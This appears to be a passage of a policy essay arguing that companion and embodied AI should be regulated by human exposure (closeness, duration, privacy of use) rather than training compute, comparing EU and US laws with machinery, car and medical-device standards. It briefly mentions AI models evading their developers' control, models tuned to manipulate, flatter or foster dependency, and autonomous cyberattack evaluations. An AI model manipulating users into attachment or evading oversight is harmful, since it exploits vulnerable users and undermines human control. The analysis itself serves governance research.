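# Regulating companion and embodied AI by human exposure instead of capability

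## The question and the basic terms

Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI usually reserve the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. Many judge a model's power by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. An alternative would sort AI products by human exposure, meaning how close a system comes to people, how long they use it and how privately. This approach matters most for companion AI and embodied AI. Companion AI can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations. Embodied AI senses and acts through a physical body, as home robots, care robots and talking toys do.

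A teenager spends an hour alone every night talking to a companion app. The app runs on a modest language model, stores what she tells it and brings it up again later. Meanwhile, an insurance firm uses a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, to write and test code. The firm's engineers set the model's tasks and review its output. Which system's developer should have the heavier legal duties?

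A compute rule puts them on the developer of the coding model, because training it took far more computation. An exposure rule puts them on the maker of the app, because the app has a minor's undivided attention every night and the coding model has little contact with anyone's private life. A very capable model could harm people who have never used it, for instance if someone used it for hacking. Compute rules exist mainly to address such dangers, while exposure rules address harm to people from their contact with a product.

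Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, make a similar contrast with cars. Careful, experienced drivers taking heavy Ford pickups down a narrow street at 10 mph are less dangerous than inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90, even though the pickups are more powerful. Frazier and Reddie apply this point to the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, all of which, they write, treat compute as a proxy for risk. They want regulators or rating bodies to examine whether a model's training data suits its proposed use, which differs considerably from regulating by exposure.

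### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Safety regulators in other fields distinguish what a thing can do from what happens when people are exposed to it. *Hazard vs. Risk*, a short explainer from the EU's food safety authority (EFSA), describes a shark in the sea as a hazard and swimming with the shark as a risk.

The preservative methylisothiazolinone is a fuller example. Manufacturers put it in industrial coatings and also in face creams, shampoos and baby lotions, according to AICIS, the Australian government's scheme for industrial chemicals. It can cause skin allergies, so ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, has treated it as a skin sensitiser. That ability to cause harm is the hazard, and it exists whether or not anyone comes into contact with the chemical. A sealed drum of it in a paint warehouse has the full hazard, but nobody gets a rash from it. A face cream contains only a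 tiny amount, but its owner rubs it into her skin each morning and leaves it there all day.

Exposure is the contact between a person and a hazard, described by closeness, duration, frequency and setting. EU cosmetics law allows the preservative methylisothiazolinone in shampoo but not in face cream, because face cream stays on the skin longer. Manufacturers could once use it at up to 100 parts per million in any cosmetic. The EU's scientific committee on consumer safety then found that level unsafe, and concluded that no safe level had been adequately demonstrated for products that stay on the skin. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1198* (2016) banned the preservative from those products. The committee accepted 15 parts per million for products that people rinse off, and *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1224* (2017) adopted that limit. Both rules remain in the European Commission's *List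 of Preservatives Allowed in Cosmetic Products* (2026).

A tier is a class of products or AI systems that carry the same legal duties. Shampoo and face cream, for example, are in different tiers. Capability tiers depend on training compute or a model's test performance, while exposure tiers depend on how closely, how long and how privately a system operates with people.

Vulnerability is whatever makes one person more susceptible than another to the same contact. Someone already allergic to the preservative can react to doses that other people tolerate. In the ECHA file, the authority that proposed the preservative's classification accepted that a threshold of 600 parts per million would not protect such people. Age can also affect vulnerability. The Commission's list bars another preservative, salicylic acid, from products for children under three.

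The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). The definition doesn't mention exposure or vulnerability, but both affect risk, since longer contact can make harm more likely and a frailer user can suffer more from it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that EU institutions have never published a specific method for calculating risk under the Act.

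Some legal scholars already use "exposure" in a different sense. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) borrows a model from climate science in which risk results from hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response (the existing safeguards). "Exposure" there means the things within the hazard's reach, which for AI are mostly rights and values such as privacy, health or education. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the word the same way. In this sense the teenager's exposure is her health and privacy, whereas in the toxicologist's sense it is an hour a night, alone, for however many months the habit lasts. A proposal to grade AI products by exposure needs the toxicologist's sense, because a right to health has no duration to grade.

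### Which systems count as companions

Some products are clearly AI companions. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes an AI companion as a form of conversational AI and gives commercial examples. Replika lets users project their companion into the room through augmented reality. Kindroid lets them build several characters that together form a support system. On Nika AI, once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry about it, including its supposed feelings.

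General-purpose assistants, the chatbots that companies offer for many tasks, are harder to classify because some users also treat them as confidants. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour in language models, reports that current systems of all kinds often implicitly encourage emotional attachment, including those not sold as companions. This is the reason to define companion AI by the relationships a system can sustain rather than by its marketing.

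Estimates of companion use depend heavily on how "companion" is defined. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52% of them used companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. But the surveyors counted any digital friend or character that a teenager can talk to at will, and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes that this included tools like ChatGPT. A few months later, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reported that only 16% of teenagers of the same ages had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the "nearly three in four" figure probably includes a lot of use that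 few people would call a relationship. The teenager in the opening example belongs to a much smaller group.

Embodied AI is easier to define than companion AI, because a system either has a physical body or does not. Replika's augmented-reality figure counts only as companion AI because it cannot bump into anyone, even though it appears to stand in the room. A talking toy is both companion and embodied if a child can build a lasting relationship with it.

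### Closeness, intimacy, duration and privacy

The phrase "how close a system comes to people" can refer to physical closeness or emotional intimacy, and a regulator would have to measure the two differently. Physical closeness is about distance, touch and force, and a robot that lifts a patient out of bed ranks high on it. Emotional intimacy comes from personal disclosure, remembered history and a felt relationship, and it doesn't require a body. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, reports that a forgotten detail, a change of model or an outage can feel to users like a disruption in a relationship, where users of ordinary software would see a technical fault. A robot vacuum cleaner shares a floor with its owner every day but usually creates no such intimacy.

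Duration here means hours of human contact. The coding model may run around the clock while its engineers spend twenty minutes a day with it. The pattern of use also varies, since an hour can be one long session or twelve short ones, and a year of light use differs from a month of heavy use. Duration may matter because harm could build up over many conversations that each look harmless when read alone. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, but adds that these accounts do not establish causation. It also cites an eating-disorder support chatbot that its operators suspended in 2023 after users reported repeated advice to lose weight and count calories. That chatbot followed fixed rules and generated no text of its own, so training compute would not have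 indicated its risk.

Privacy of use means that a person uses the system where nobody else sees or hears the exchange. It differs from data privacy, which is the security of what the company stores, and from the feeling of not being judged. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* notes that people often feel less social risk in confiding in a machine than in another person, but that this feeling is not evidence of how secure the system is. The teenager in her bedroom uses the app in private and feels unjudged, though the company may keep every word. Privacy of use matters for an exposure tier because it means no parent, friend or teacher can notice if something goes wrong.

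### What a rule can attach to

A lawmaker who wants to sort AI products has to pick some fact that triggers the duties, and the candidates fall into four groups.

Regulation can target the model itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses "model" only for the trained parameters and their architecture, and "system" for the wider product. The distinction affects who is regulated, since one company may train a model and another may build a companion app on it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat California's vetoed SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, as the typical model-based rule.

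Intended use is the purpose for which a provider puts a system on the market. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes the EU AI Act as organised around intended use, with a separate definition for general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should generally target the applications and consequences of AI, and use technical properties only in narrow circumstances. The same paper concedes that this is difficult for general-purpose AI, because developers build a model before anyone has settled what it is for.

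A rule can also apply to a design feature, whatever the provider says the product is for. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) examines several candidates, including the lack of a natural endpoint to the relationship and a tendency to make users feel protective of the companion. Rules could also cover simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. Both are forms of relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning behaviour that invites users to become attached to the model.

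Actual exposure is the contact that people actually have with a product once they own it. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, give the example of a cleaning robot that becomes an elderly person's main companion with no change to its specifications.

Applied to the opening pair, the four targets sort as follows.

| The rule attaches to | Trigger for heavier duties | Companion app | Coding model |
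|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Training compute or test results | Lower tier | Higher tier |
| The intended use | The provider's stated purpose | Higher only if the law lists companionship | Higher only if the law lists the firm's use |
| A design feature | For example simulated emotion or no natural endpoint | Higher tier | Lower tier |
| Actual exposure | Closeness, duration and privacy of use | Higher tier | Lower tier |

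Rules based on design features and rules based on actual exposure give the same result for this pair, but they can differ in other cases. If the app's users spent only five minutes a month on it, a design rule would still apply in full, while an exposure rule would become less strict. If the teenager moved her nightly conversations to a plain general-purpose assistant, the exposure rule would still apply to them, but the design rule might not. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead favour regulating the company that develops the most powerful systems, but they are concerned with catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and their paper does not discuss companionship.

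### Partial versions of the proposal

Several writers have adopted parts of the exposure idea. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, recommends that the EU classify AI services with significant "relationship-forming potential" as high-risk. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which analyses 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions, suggests tiers based on a companion's potential for emotional dependency, with stricter requirements for romantic roles. Both proposals classify a product by its possible effects on users, so the hours people actually spend with it would not change its classification.

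Hayes (2026), in *AI Systems that Perform Intimacy Need New Governance Frameworks*, wants Canada to govern chatbots as systems that perform relationships. She reports that the young people in a citizens' assembly she co-leads described subtle, cumulative effects. The duties she proposes, such as safety by design and evaluation before harm occurs, do not vary with amount of use. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) does tie a duty to actual attachment. If users have demonstrably formed an intimate bond with a system, its maker would have to consult them and give notice before altering it. That duty applies only to changes to the product.

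Ning and Ding come closest to the full scheme. They propose scoring a system's physical embodiment and the frequency, duration and emotional depth of its contact with people, then repeating the assessment after release. Their scores don't account for whether a person uses the system alone or with others, and no published proposal seems to set tiers by closeness, duration and privacy together.

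## What compute and capability thresholds measure

Capability tiers, unlike exposure tiers, are already law. The EU and California have enacted them, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws use training compute, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### The EU's threshold

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a figure that remains in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models that can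 generate language.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, lists the developer's other duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. The EU postponed several other parts of the Act in 2026 but left these duties on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

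The 10^25 line is only a presumption, and a developer can contest it with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these concern the model itself, such as its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use, but two count users. Under one, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users.

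The Act's capability tier already includes a small element of exposure. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, worked out how the Commission could measure it. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Companies would report each month how many users had sent more than a minimum number of requests, set high enough to exclude one-off visitors but low enough to include casual users. Röttger and colleagues assume that nobody can know what the conversations are about.

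On this count, a teenager who confides in a companion for an hour every night and a student who looks up a few definitions a month are each one user. Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach might matter only once a model has millions of users, so a model that served only a small companion app would not qualify, however devoted its users. Their main concern is bias, since a slight political slant in a popular chatbot could shift public opinion even if it barely affected any one user. They argue that such harms don't require frontier capability and are almost certainly happening already, though probably less severe than the catastrophes that capability rules address.

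### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The two laws' definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, are nearly identical because New York amended its act to follow California's closely, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026.

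Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, including its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which covers how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they use outside assessors and how they secure unreleased models.

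Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight;
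- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a companion app made a thousand people severely dependent on it over two years. Neither law would count this as a catastrophe, even if the app ran on a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, because the harms would be separate and none would be caused by a weapon, a crime or an escape. Lowering the compute threshold would bring more companion models into the tier without requiring anyone to assess emotional dependence.

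Federal law may displace both state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care for AI firms.

### Capability levels in company frameworks

California and New York require the largest developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but let each company choose its own. Several companies had already set such thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

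OpenAI's first version, from 2023, also tracked persuasion, but the company dropped that category in 2025. In September of that year, Google DeepMind added a similar one to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This is closer to the worry about companions than anything in the two state laws, but it still concerns what a model could do on a large scale. The hours a lonely user spends talking to the model in an evening would not affect the rating.

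### The case for capability tiers

The best argument for capability tiers is that some AI systems endanger people who never come near them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Still, if a criminal used such a model to attack a hospital, patients who had never interacted with it would suffer. A rule based only on exposure would not count those patients, and it would put the model in the lowest tier if only a few engineers used it.

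Regulators can also apply a compute threshold before anyone is at risk. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross the threshold. Hours of use can't be measured until the product has users. Early action matters most where the harm is irreversible, since a regulator cannot wait for usage data on a model that might help someone build a weapon.

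Compute is fairly easy to check, too. A developer can estimate it from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false declaration. Cloud companies could help verify the hardware estimate without seeing how the model works, and none of these checks requires data about users.

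Compute thresholds apply to few companies because large training runs are expensive. A university laboratory or a small start-up will rarely cross them. Erben and colleagues think the thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. They recommend using it as a first filter, then using other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. An exposure rule that covered every companion app and talking toy would need a much larger regulator.

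These are good reasons to keep capability tiers for cyberattacks and weapons, but they do not show that such tiers can also sort companion products. Heim and Koessler's argument is about large-scale societal harm.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure of capability

Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide even to catastrophic risks. One reason is that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains. A model under a fixed threshold today can therefore be more capable than one that crossed it a few years ago.

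Another is post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour with human feedback, worked examples or reinforcement learning after pre-training it to predict text. Erben and colleagues note that post-training can greatly improve particular skills with modest compute. Its share of compute is also growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when frontier laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

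Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also use more compute when they answer, because they work through a problem at length before replying. This inference compute improves the answers but is not part of the training total, so the same model's capability can vary with how long its operator lets it run before answering.

Compute thresholds can miss small models derived from large ones. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and this training may need little compute. An earlier RAISE bill from the New York State Senate defined distillation and counted some distilled models as frontier models. The later amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause in its definitions. The EU's guidelines partly close this gap by treating a smaller variant as a general-purpose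 model if the larger model it came from met the test.

Regulators can adjust a threshold, but it is unclear whether they should raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering models with the same capabilities, while regulators' limited capacity is a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggest a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

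A moving threshold makes sense for hacking because an old model becomes less dangerous as defenders acquire better tools. It is harder to justify for companions. If a teenager is attached to a model from 2024, the release of a much larger model in 2026 doesn't weaken her attachment, but it could move her companion into a lower tier.

### The dispute over perplexity

Because compute is an indirect measure, some AI developers want to measure models directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure.

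Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each next token, a token being a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually come next have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options each time.

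Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A company could keep its model's perplexity just within the limit and improve the model's skills by other means.

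Perplexity, like compute, is less informative about what a developer does after pre-training than about pre-training itself. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally gave better text prediction, so the two measures tend to agree about pre-training. The later stage may matter most for a companion, because that is when a developer can make a model warm, flattering or reluctant to say goodbye. Such changes need not improve its text prediction.

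### A companion model below the EU's line

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The factor of 6 is used because training takes about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction.

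Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The model's training compute is 63% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 6% of the American threshold. A developer who fine-tuned the model would have to add more than half of the original training compute to reach the EU threshold. The largest model in the same family, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

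Yet relationship-seeking versions of Llama-3.1-70B produced attachment in users in a trial reported in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). A model can therefore produce attachment without crossing any of the three compute thresholds. Larger models might produce stronger attachment, and if so, compute might still rank companions in roughly the right order.

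### Does influence grow with scale?

The best large-scale evidence on a related question comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group.

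Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in opinion. Two releases of GPT-4o differed by about 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. The techniques that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

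The result for the smallest models especially weakens the case for compute thresholds. Hackenburg and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. Together they were about as persuasive as an ordinary release of GPT-4o. By the same approximation as before, training Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of the EU's threshold, though this leaves out the compute for the second model.

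These numbers cannot be assumed to apply to companions, because changing someone's view of a policy in one short conversation is very different from becoming their confidant over several months. But the numbers do make it doubtful that compute would rank companions well. If attachment works at all like persuasion, a regulator would learn more from how a developer tuned and instructed its model than from the size of the training run.

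## How product safety rules grade closeness and contact time

Regulators of machinery, cars, medical devices and radio equipment already base some of a manufacturer's duties on the product's contact with people. None of their rules concern companionship, but they include answers to questions that an exposure tier for AI would raise, such as how to count many short sessions and whether a manufacturer's stated purpose should decide how its product is classified.

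### Machinery: ISO 13849-1

The international standard ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. One example is a light curtain, which stops a press when a hand crosses its beam. The designer has to decide how reliable this protection must be, and the standard offers a graph for the purpose, which Certifico's *10 steps to performance level* reproduces. It has three branching points:

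- severity (S), which is S1 for slight, normally reversible injuries and S2 for serious injuries or death;
- frequency or duration of exposure (F), which is F1 if low and F2 if high;
- possibility of avoidance (P), which is P1 if a person could get out of the way in time and P2 if that is scarcely possible.

The branches lead to a required performance level from a, the least demanding, to e.

| | Avoidable (P1) | Scarcely avoidable (P2) |
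|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, low exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, high exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, low exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, high exposure | d | e |

Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates. At level a, the protection may fail dangerously up to about once in 10,000 hours of operation. At level d the limit is once in a million hours, and at level e once in ten million.

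TechOverflow's *ISO 13849* (2026) rates exposure as high (F2) if a person meets the hazard more than once every 15 minutes, or if the total exposure time exceeds one-twentieth of the machine's operating time. For a machine that runs through an eight-hour shift, that is more than 24 minutes. One such shift a month is enough for F2, and a designer who has no data must assume it.

Suppose a metal press could crush a hand, which makes it S2, and its ram comes down too fast for anyone to pull away, which makes it P2. An automatic feeder supplies the metal, and the operator reaches in once an hour for 30 seconds to clear scraps. She reaches in eight times per shift, for a total of four minutes. That exposure is F1, so the light curtain must meet level d.

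The factory then removes the feeder, and she places a piece by hand every 20 seconds. Her exposure is now F2, so the required level rises to e. At that level, the protection is allowed to fail only a tenth as often, even though the press is no more dangerous than before.

Exceeding either cut-off is enough for a grade of F2. If the operator reached in for five seconds every ten minutes, her total would still be four minutes a shift, but the frequency would make her exposure F2. One 30-minute cleaning session per shift would be F2 because of its length. A maker therefore can't avoid F2 by splitting one long exposure into many short ones.

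The graph is equivalent to a simple sum. If s, f and p are 0 for the lower branch and 1 for the higher, and the levels a to e are numbered 1 to 5, then

required level = 1 + 2s + f + p.

Severity counts twice as much as exposure. Frequent contact with a minor hazard that is hard to avoid leads to level c, as does rare contact with a serious hazard that is easy to avoid.

The grades are less exact than the arithmetic makes them look. Nix (2023), a machine-safety consultant, stresses in *Safety of Machinery* that the graph is guidance for setting the required level and does not replace a risk assessment. He also objects to the 2023 edition's methods for working out what level a finished control system achieves, arguing that two of them can give results at least one level apart for the same circuit. If so, the choice of method can matter as much as the difference between low and high exposure.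 Nix also notes that the edition permits AI in safety controls without adding requirements for it, which is a gap for robots that rely on AI to avoid hurting people.

A companion rule would have to measure use against the person's day instead of copying the one-twentieth cut-off, which is based on the machine's operating time. A press can run with nobody near it, but a companion app converses only when someone is there to talk to. Every user is therefore exposed for all of the app's operating time, so the teenager who talks to it for an hour a night and someone who chats for five minutes a month would both be F2.

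### Cars: ISO 26262

The car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults, ISO 26262, has a similar structure with finer steps. Engineers pair a possible fault, such as locked steering, with a driving situation in which it would be dangerous, then rate severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3. Controllability is the chance that the driver or someone else could prevent the harm, and C3 means that chance is lowest.

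The standard's guidance grades exposure by the share of driving time the situation takes up. Less than 1% is E2, 1% to 10% is E3, and more than 10% is E4. Engineers can instead grade it by frequency, where E1 is a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year and E4 is one that occurs on almost every drive.

Here too the table reduces to a sum of the three ratings. A total of 10 gives integrity level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If a fault could kill and few drivers could control it, severity and controllability are both 3. When the dangerous situation takes up more than a tenth of driving time, the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the level is D. When it takes up less than a hundredth, the level is B.

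Exposure can therefore move a car component by three levels, from A to D, while severity can move it by two at most. In machinery, severity counts for more. The two standards use the same factors but weight them differently, so a lawmaker could not take the weights for companion AI from precedent.

"Exposure" has a narrower meaning in ISO 26262 than in the rest of this comparison. It is the likelihood of being in a particular driving situation, which engineers measure relative to total driving time, so spending more hours in the car doesn't by itself raise it. The number of cars sold doesn't affect the rating either, and a fault gets the same level in a model with 500 owners as in one with five million. By contrast, the EU AI Act's criteria for systemic risk include the number of registered users.

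### Medical devices: time and invasiveness

EU medical device law comes nearest to grading closeness and duration together. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Independent inspection bodies examine devices in higher classes more closely, and makers of class III devices and implants must usually run a clinical investigation before sale. After sale, makers of IIb and III devices must update their safety reports at least once a year, and makers of IIa devices at least every two years.

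Annex VIII of the regulation defines three durations. Transient use is normally intended to last less than 60 minutes without a break, short-term use between 60 minutes and 30 days, and long-term use more than 30 days. The annex combines these with how far a device enters the body. The table shows the usual results for devices with no power source and omits many special cases.

| Where the device goes | Transient | Short-term | Long-term |
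|---|---|---|---|
| On intact skin | I | I | I |
| In the mouth, ear canal or nose | I | I | IIa |
| In another body opening | I | IIa | IIb |
| Into the body through surgery | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Through surgery, in direct contact with the heart or brain | III | III | III |

Contact time affects a device's class only in the middle of the risk scale. A support bandage stays in class I however many months a patient wears it, and an instrument made specifically for use on the heart is in class III even if it touches the heart for ten seconds. An exposure tier for AI could work the same way, with hours of use deciding the tier only for products that are neither trivial in risk nor dangerous from the first minute.

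Software is classified under a separate rule that does not depend on duration of use. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I. The law's most elaborate grading by time therefore applies to catheters and implants but not to software, the type of medical device most like a chatbot.

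The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would put some software in lower classes. The new rule would take into account how critical the patient's situation is but, again, not the hours of contact. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union reported that its working party was still examining the proposal.

A companion app sold only for companionship would not come under these rules, because a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

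### What counts as continuous use

A duration class is easy to evade if the count restarts whenever use stops. Annex VIII therefore has two rules on continuous use. The first counts use as continuous despite temporary interruptions, such as removing a device to clean it. Whether a break is temporary depends on how long it is compared with the periods of use before and after it. The second adds together the use of successive devices if the maker intends each one to be replaced immediately by another of the same type.

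The second rule matters for a device like a ureteric catheter, a tube that drains urine from the kidney. If a manufacturer told doctors to fit a new one every 25 days, no single catheter would exceed the 30-day threshold. But two in a row make 50 days of continuous use, so the device counts as long-term.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021), written by representatives of the EU member states, gives further examples. A surgeon may use a scalpel throughout an operation that lasts several hours, but each cut takes seconds, so the scalpel is a transient device. Taking contact lenses out overnight to clean them counts as a real stop rather than a temporary removal. Only the uninterrupted period of wear counts, for example 16 hours, even if the owner wears lenses every day for years. The group revised its guidance in April 2026, mainly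 to clarify it, according to NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026).

By the same reasoning, nightly conversations with a companion would never add up to long-term use, because the teenager's hour is followed by a 23-hour break, much longer in proportion than the lens wearer's. Her five-hundredth night would be in the same class as her first. The continuous-use rule stops a maker from dividing one long period of use into short ones, but it does not account for habitual use.

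Two other points in the guidance might help a lawmaker who wanted to cover habitual use. First, duration can mean how long the effect lasts. For a cream that takes seconds to apply, the relevant duration is the hours it stays on the skin. Second, use counts as continuous unless the maker can show that every component of the device is gone between uses. One could argue that a companion that remembers last night's conversation and sends a message about it at breakfast is not entirely gone between sessions. That would considerably stretch a rule about physical residues, though, and a new law would do better to count repeated use directly.

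### Counting days instead of minutes: ISO 10993-1

A separate standard, ISO 10993-1, already counts repeated use. It helps makers decide which biological tests a medical device needs, such as tests for irritation or cancer. ISO published the sixth edition, *Biological evaluation of medical devices*, in November 2025, with new guidance on calculating exposure.

The biocompatibility standard for medical devices grades contact by tissue and duration. It lists four types of tissue: intact skin, intact mucous membranes, damaged surfaces or internal tissues other than blood, and circulating blood. Contact can be limited (up to 24 hours), prolonged (up to 30 days) or long-term. Makers must consider more kinds of harm as contact becomes closer or longer. For example, they must now assess genetic damage for all devices with prolonged contact, unless the device touches only skin (NSAI, *New revision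 of important biocompatibility standard published*, 2026).

The new edition's main unit is the contact day. NAMSA's *ISO 10993-1:2025 Updates* explains that any contact during a day, however brief, makes it a contact day. If a patient uses a device every day, the exposure period is the number of calendar days from first use to last, including any replacements. If at least 24 hours pass between uses, the maker counts only the days with contact.

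The choice of unit can completely change the result. Suppose someone uses a product for 50 minutes a night, for 60 nights in a row.

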